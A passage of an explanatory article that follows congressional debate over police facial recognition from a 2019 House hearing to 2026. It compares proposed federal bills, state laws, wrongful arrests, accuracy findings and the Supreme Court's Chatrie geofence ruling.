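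Jordan put this fear to Ferguson as a legal question. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court had stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list. Jordan asked whether facial recognition, as a kind of "constant disclosure", would intimidate people in the same way. "It is the same First Amendment problem, yes," Ferguson told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform.

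The comparison works well for a camera that lists everyone at a political meeting. It fits cameras in general less well, because Alabama had demanded private records, while people in a street have already let others see them. A court could accept Jordan's point about the meeting without finding that every face search violates the First Amendment.

Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, then told the witnesses that they had "hit the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together". He offered to work on legislation, and Cummings called this "music to my ears". Neither man said what the legislation should contain. Cummings later said the open question was whether to have "an all-out moratorium" while Congress worked on improving the process.

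Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, asked about China. Ferguson said that the Chinese government used facial recognition to watch religious minorities and dissenters and to shame jaywalkers. "The scariest thing", he added, was that the same technology could appear on the streets of Washington the next day, because no law prevented it. Grothman wondered whether an American government might use it to identify people with unpopular views, such as at a gun show. Garvie answered that a working group that included the FBI had warned in 2011 that face recognition could become a form of social control.

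Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, was less alarmed than some other members. At the June hearing he compared facial recognition to the hidden street cameras and licence plate readers that police already used. He stressed that a human investigator still had to establish probable cause before making an arrest. He wanted Congress to watch the technology closely, but called it potentially "a very valuable tool".

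Cummings had a personal reason for concern. In 2015 he had walked with protesters in Baltimore after the death of Freddie Gray, a black man who was fatally injured in police custody. The ACLU later released documents about Geofeedia, a company that had worked with the Baltimore County police during the protests. Geofeedia, describing its own product, said that officers ran photos from social media through facial recognition to find "rioters with outstanding warrants and arrest them directly from the crowd". In his opening statement Cummings said that police had used facial recognition to find and arrest protesters, but when questioning the witnesses he said that they "may have used" it.

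He asked the witnesses how widespread use of facial recognition at protests would affect the right to assemble. Ferguson replied that it was "fundamentally un-American to chill that kind of protest", and that Baltimore showed the danger of combining public surveillance with pictures from social media. Alexander, despite his doubts about a moratorium, called it "the wrong use of this technology".

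If Geofeedia's account was accurate, the police had legal grounds to arrest the people they were looking for. But an arrest warrant for one person in a crowd does not justify identifying everyone else, and Ferguson's proposed ban would have prohibited this kind of search.

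## What became of the proposals, 2019 to 2026

Congress had enacted neither of Ferguson's proposals by December 2026. Elijah Cummings, who had welcomed the offer to work on a bipartisan bill, died five months after the hearing. The bills that members introduced stayed in committee.

Ferguson is known to have testified to Congress on facial recognition only once, in 2019. He was not a witness when a House Judiciary subcommittee examined police use of the technology on 13 July 2021, or when its successor discussed criminal uses of AI on 16 July 2025. His fullest later statement on the subject is his 2021 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, in which he recommended tighter limits than he had proposed to Congress.

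### The federal bills

Two months after the hearing, eight House Democrats introduced the *FACE Protection Act of 2019*, which went no further than the committee that had heard Ferguson. The bill would have required federal agencies to get a court order before running facial recognition on any photograph held by the government. Ferguson had proposed much the same rule for government photo databases. The bill shared a weakness with his proposal. It required "probable cause for the application of such technology" without specifying whether the person in the picture had to be the suspect.

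Three other bills took different approaches. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act* in the Senate in November 2019. The first *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act* followed in June 2020, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*US SB4084*, 2020). Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a later version in 2023. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *Facial Recognition Act* in 2022 and again in 2025.

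| | Warrant Act (2019) | Moratorium Act (2023) | Facial Recognition Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal agencies | Federal agencies; states and cities that want certain grants | Federal, state and local police |
| What it bans | Tracking a person for more than 72 hours without a court order | Every use that Congress has not authorised in detail | Tracking or observing people through live or stored video; searches of body camera images; immigration enforcement |
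| Standard for other searches | None for a single identification | Left to a future law | Court order, with probable cause of a serious violent felony |
| Records | Judges report on orders | Left to a future law, which must provide for audits | Search logs, public reports, yearly audits, disclosure to people arrested |
| Latest status | Died in committee | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee since July 2025 |

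Despite its name, the Warrant Act would not have required a warrant for the most common police searches. Reason's *Senators Introduce Bill To Limit Facial Recognition Technology* noted that federal officers could still use the software to identify people, as long as they did not go on to track them. Officers could have put a camera outside Ferguson's hypothetical gun show and listed everyone who went in without a warrant. The members who shared outrage in 2019 had not agreed on what to ban. The Warrant Act was the weakest of the three bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor.

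The Moratorium Act was close to what Neema Singh Guliani had requested on behalf of the ACLU. It covered photographs as well as video, so it would have stopped federal searches of mugshots. It made no exception for emergencies or missing children. States and cities would have lost money from a federal policing grant unless they adopted a similar ban.

The Act set no end date for the ban, which would have lasted until Congress passed a second law specifying which agencies could use the technology, for what purposes, and with what minimum accuracy rates. A deadlock in Congress, which lets police keep using the technology when there is no statute, would therefore have kept the ban on federal agencies in place.

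### How the Facial Recognition Act compares with Ferguson's plan

Lieu's bill comes closest to combining Ferguson's two proposals. It would ban "face surveillance", the term Ferguson had used, and require a court order to search photo databases. There is no evidence that Lieu took either idea from him.

In several ways the bill is closer to what Ferguson wanted in 2021 than to his testimony. It limits searches to investigations of serious violent felonies, bans tracking even a known suspect through camera footage, and lets people sue over unlawful searches, with damages of at least $50,000 for each violation.

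Robbery counts as a serious violent felony, so a detective with a clear picture of a shop robber could still search the mugshots. A prosecutor would have to apply for a court order, and police would have seven days to run the search. But police could not set a camera to look for the robber, even if a judge found the evidence sufficient.

The bill also softens Ferguson's necessity requirement. Like the Wiretap Act, it would accept an explanation that other methods were "reasonably unlikely to succeed".

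Ferguson proposed requiring police to explain why they expect to find the face in a particular database. The bill has no equivalent rule. Instead, every six months, custodians of mugshot databases would have to remove photos of children, people released without charge, and people who were acquitted or had their charges dropped. That protects innocent people more reliably than an affidavit, because police cannot match a photo that has been removed.

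Ferguson had left others to write the rules for emergencies, and the bill includes some. Police would not need an order to identify a crime victim, an unconscious person or a child named in an AMBER Alert, the American public warning about abducted children. If somebody's life was in immediate danger, they could search first and apply to a court within 12 hours.

These exceptions apply only to searches of photo databases. Lieu's bill bans face surveillance without exception. Police who had found a child could use the software to identify the child, but they could not scan a city's cameras to find one, so the ban would apply even in Ferguson's hardest case.

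The bill is much more specific about records than Ferguson was. Judges would report every year on the orders they granted. Prosecutors would report every year on the orders they sought and the number of resulting arrests and convictions, with the race, sex and age of the people concerned. In 2019 the FBI could not tell the committee how many arrests its searches had led to. An agency that failed an audit would have to stop using facial recognition until it corrected the violations.

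Under the bill, anyone arrested after a search would receive the picture police used, any changes they made to it, and the full list of candidates in order. Ferguson had said only that the record should be suitable to give to the defence. The drawback is that defendants would receive the faces of innocent lookalikes, which the bill does not require courts to seal. The bill would not require anyone to tell people whom police searched for but never arrested.

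Like the federal minimum standards Ferguson proposed, the bill would leave stricter state and local laws in place. It would cut a federal policing grant by 15 per cent for states and cities that substantially failed to comply.

As of September 2026, LegiScan showed no action on the bill since its referral to committee on 23 July 2025. The bill's main committee is House Judiciary, which Jim Jordan chairs. Jordan said in 2017 that he was working with Lieu on legislation, but he was not among the bill's five original sponsors, who were all Democrats.

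### State laws

Massachusetts has required a court order for most police facial recognition searches since 2021. Police don't have to show probable cause, only reasonable grounds to believe that the information would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court found a nearly identical test in the Stored Communications Act too weak for phone location records. State senator Cynthia Creem has since proposed requiring a warrant, as IAPP reported in *Massachusetts senator introduces bill limiting police use of facial recognition tech*.

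A version of Congress's budget bill in summer 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to one. Cody Venzke of the ACLU called the moratorium "sweeping" in his testimony that July, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025). Depending on how courts read its exceptions, it might have suspended state and local limits on facial recognition without setting the federal minimum that Ferguson had proposed.

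### The hearings of 2021 and 2025

The 2021 hearing addressed many of the same issues as Ferguson's. Sheila Jackson Lee, the Texas Democrat who chaired it, warned of a "clear potential for misuse", according to the Washington Examiner's *Facial recognition technology comes under congressional scrutiny* (2021). Cedric Alexander, who had testified beside Ferguson, returned and again defended the technology with conditions. He said it could "even save lives" but should not deprive people of their constitutional rights, according to Vumetric's *Regulating facial recognition technology* (2021).

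Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, wanted detailed regulation, and the Policing Project's *Testimony of Barry Friedman To the U.S. House of Representatives* (2021) described the need for it as urgent. Matthew Feeney of the libertarian Cato Institute also favoured rules aimed at the most worrying uses, and argued in written comments to the subcommittee that these need not hamper innovation. Both positions were closer to Ferguson's approach than to a complete halt.

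The Government Accountability Office told the subcommittee that it had surveyed 42 federal agencies that employed law enforcement officers, and that 20 of them owned facial recognition systems or used someone else's. Of the 14 that used outside systems in criminal investigations, 13 did not know which of these systems their employees were using. This finding strengthens Ferguson's case for a written record of each search, since an agency cannot check its officers' use of a system it does not know about.

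The 2025 hearing was mainly about scams, faked videos and other crimes committed with AI, but Lucy McBath, a Georgia Democrat, also asked about police facial recognition. She asked Venzke how it complied with "the Fourth Amendment's equal protection principles", though equal protection comes from the Fourteenth Amendment. Venzke knew of no clear ruling that facial recognition violated equal protection.

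McBath then asked what warrant requirements should apply. Venzke replied that police should not use the technology at all, which was the ACLU's position in 2019. He told the House Judiciary Committee that facial recognition "may not necessarily implicate the Fourth Amendment" and that limiting it was a policy question for legislators. Ferguson had said the same in 2019, but only about searches of government photo databases.

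### Wrongful arrests and accuracy

Robert Williams, a black man from Detroit, testified in 2021 about his arrest. Police had wrongly identified him with facial recognition, arrested him in front of his wife and children, and held him for more than thirty hours. The campaign group Fight for the Future used his case to argue for the Moratorium Act in its account of the hearing, *Facial recognition is doing harm right now* (2021).

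The warrant Ferguson proposed would not necessarily have protected Williams. Detroit police had a recording of a man stealing watches from a shop, so they could probably have shown probable cause to run a facial recognition search for him. Their mistake was to then treat a lookalike as the thief. Lieu's bill would have forbidden the search, because shoplifting is not a violent felony. It would also forbid arrests based on a match alone.

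The second rule is weaker than it sounds. McBath told the subcommittee about Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although they had not been looking for a visibly pregnant woman. They held her for 11 hours, and the charges were dismissed a month later. The software match was not the only evidence against her, since the carjacking victim had also picked her out of a set of photographs, but police had included her picture because of the match. A witness who chooses the face that most resembles the criminal may be repeating the software's mistake.

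Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

McBath also cited figures from Detroit, where police reportedly ran 129 facial recognition searches in 2020, all of them for black people, and the share the next year was 95.6 per cent. Black residents therefore bore almost all the risk of a false match, as Ferguson had feared. The high figures don't prove bias on their own, because more than three-quarters of the city's residents are black.

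The evidence on accuracy had also improved by the end of 2019. In June, a witness from the National Institute of Standards and Technology had left open the question of racial differences. In December, the institute reported that when comparing one photograph with another, many programs produced false matches for Asian and black faces at ten or more times the rate for white faces. Some of the programs it tested on database searches showed no measurable difference.

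A department can therefore reduce the problem by choosing its software carefully, but software that tests well can still make mistakes in an investigation. Venzke said at a 2025 hearing that poor lighting and grainy footage still caused errors. Andrew Bowne, who taught AI law at George Washington University and had worked as a military prosecutor, told the same hearing that he had not seen regulators set rigorous testing standards "across the board".

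### Live cameras and immigration checks

In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had for two years received live alerts on their phones when a private network of more than 200 facial recognition cameras found someone on a watch list. A city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police chief had paused the alerts that April.

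Ferguson's proposals would have forbidden police to build such a system for general scanning. They might not have stopped a private group from running the cameras and giving police the results, because he left private use for later legislation. To prevent this, a ban would need to cover information that police receive from other people's systems, as the Moratorium Act did for federal agencies.

EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection had used facial recognition over the previous year to identify people and verify their citizenship. It said that ICE did not let people refuse and kept the data for 15 years.

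Ferguson's ban on monitoring the public in general would not clearly apply to an officer who scans one person's face to check their citizenship. His warrant standard would be hard to meet, because it requires probable cause of a crime, and being in the country without permission is usually a civil matter. He wrote his rules with police investigations in mind and did not say whether they covered immigration checks. Lieu's bill, by contrast, would forbid any use of facial recognition to enforce immigration law.

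In February 2026 three Democratic senators and Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a narrower measure, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. It would ban ICE and CBP from acquiring or using facial recognition and make them delete the data they had collected, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026).

### *Chatrie* and the pace of the courts

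A robbery case from the month of Ferguson's testimony bore out his warning about the pace of the courts. In May 2019 a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide data on phones near the building at the time. The data led them to Okello Chatrie.

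The U.S. Supreme Court decided his case on 29 June 2026, more than seven years after the robbery. The Court has still not decided a case on police facial recognition, and Congress passed no statute on the subject during those years.

The Court held 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a Fourth Amendment search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Alito, whose preference for legislation Ferguson had cited in 2019, dissented.

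The ruling helps the argument for protecting faces, partly because it concerned only about two hours of data. *Carpenter* had found that obtaining seven days of data was a search, and left shorter periods undecided. If judges treat face tracking like phone location data, police could need a warrant to use a camera network to retrace someone's movements over an afternoon. The 72 hours of warrantless tracking that the Warrant Act would have allowed now look far too generous.

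Second, the decision further weakens the old rule on shared information, which had left Ferguson unsure about photographs held by private firms. But a photograph posted publicly is much less private than a location log.

*Chatrie* does not make every face search a Fourth Amendment search. A phone can be tracked wherever its owner carries it, including at home, while a street camera records only the people who pass it. The ruling also does not contradict Ferguson's view that the Court was unlikely to require a warrant for searching mugshots.

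The Justices did not decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid. They sent that question back to the federal appeals court in Virginia, whose judges had earlier split seven to seven, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

The answer could affect Ferguson's case for a ban, which relied on the argument that no judge can find probable cause against everybody. A geofence warrant also starts with everybody in a particular place. If courts accept a narrow one, police could argue that a judge may let them identify every face seen near a crime scene during a single hour. Ferguson could still object that this would frighten people away from protests, but his argument about probable cause would be weaker.

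A state court has already required disclosure to a defendant. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey prosecutors charged a man with robbery after New York police identified him through facial recognition. An appeals court held that his lawyers were entitled to information about the software, including its error rates, and about how police had used it. The decision binds only New Jersey's courts, and defendants cannot benefit from it unless they know that police ran a search.
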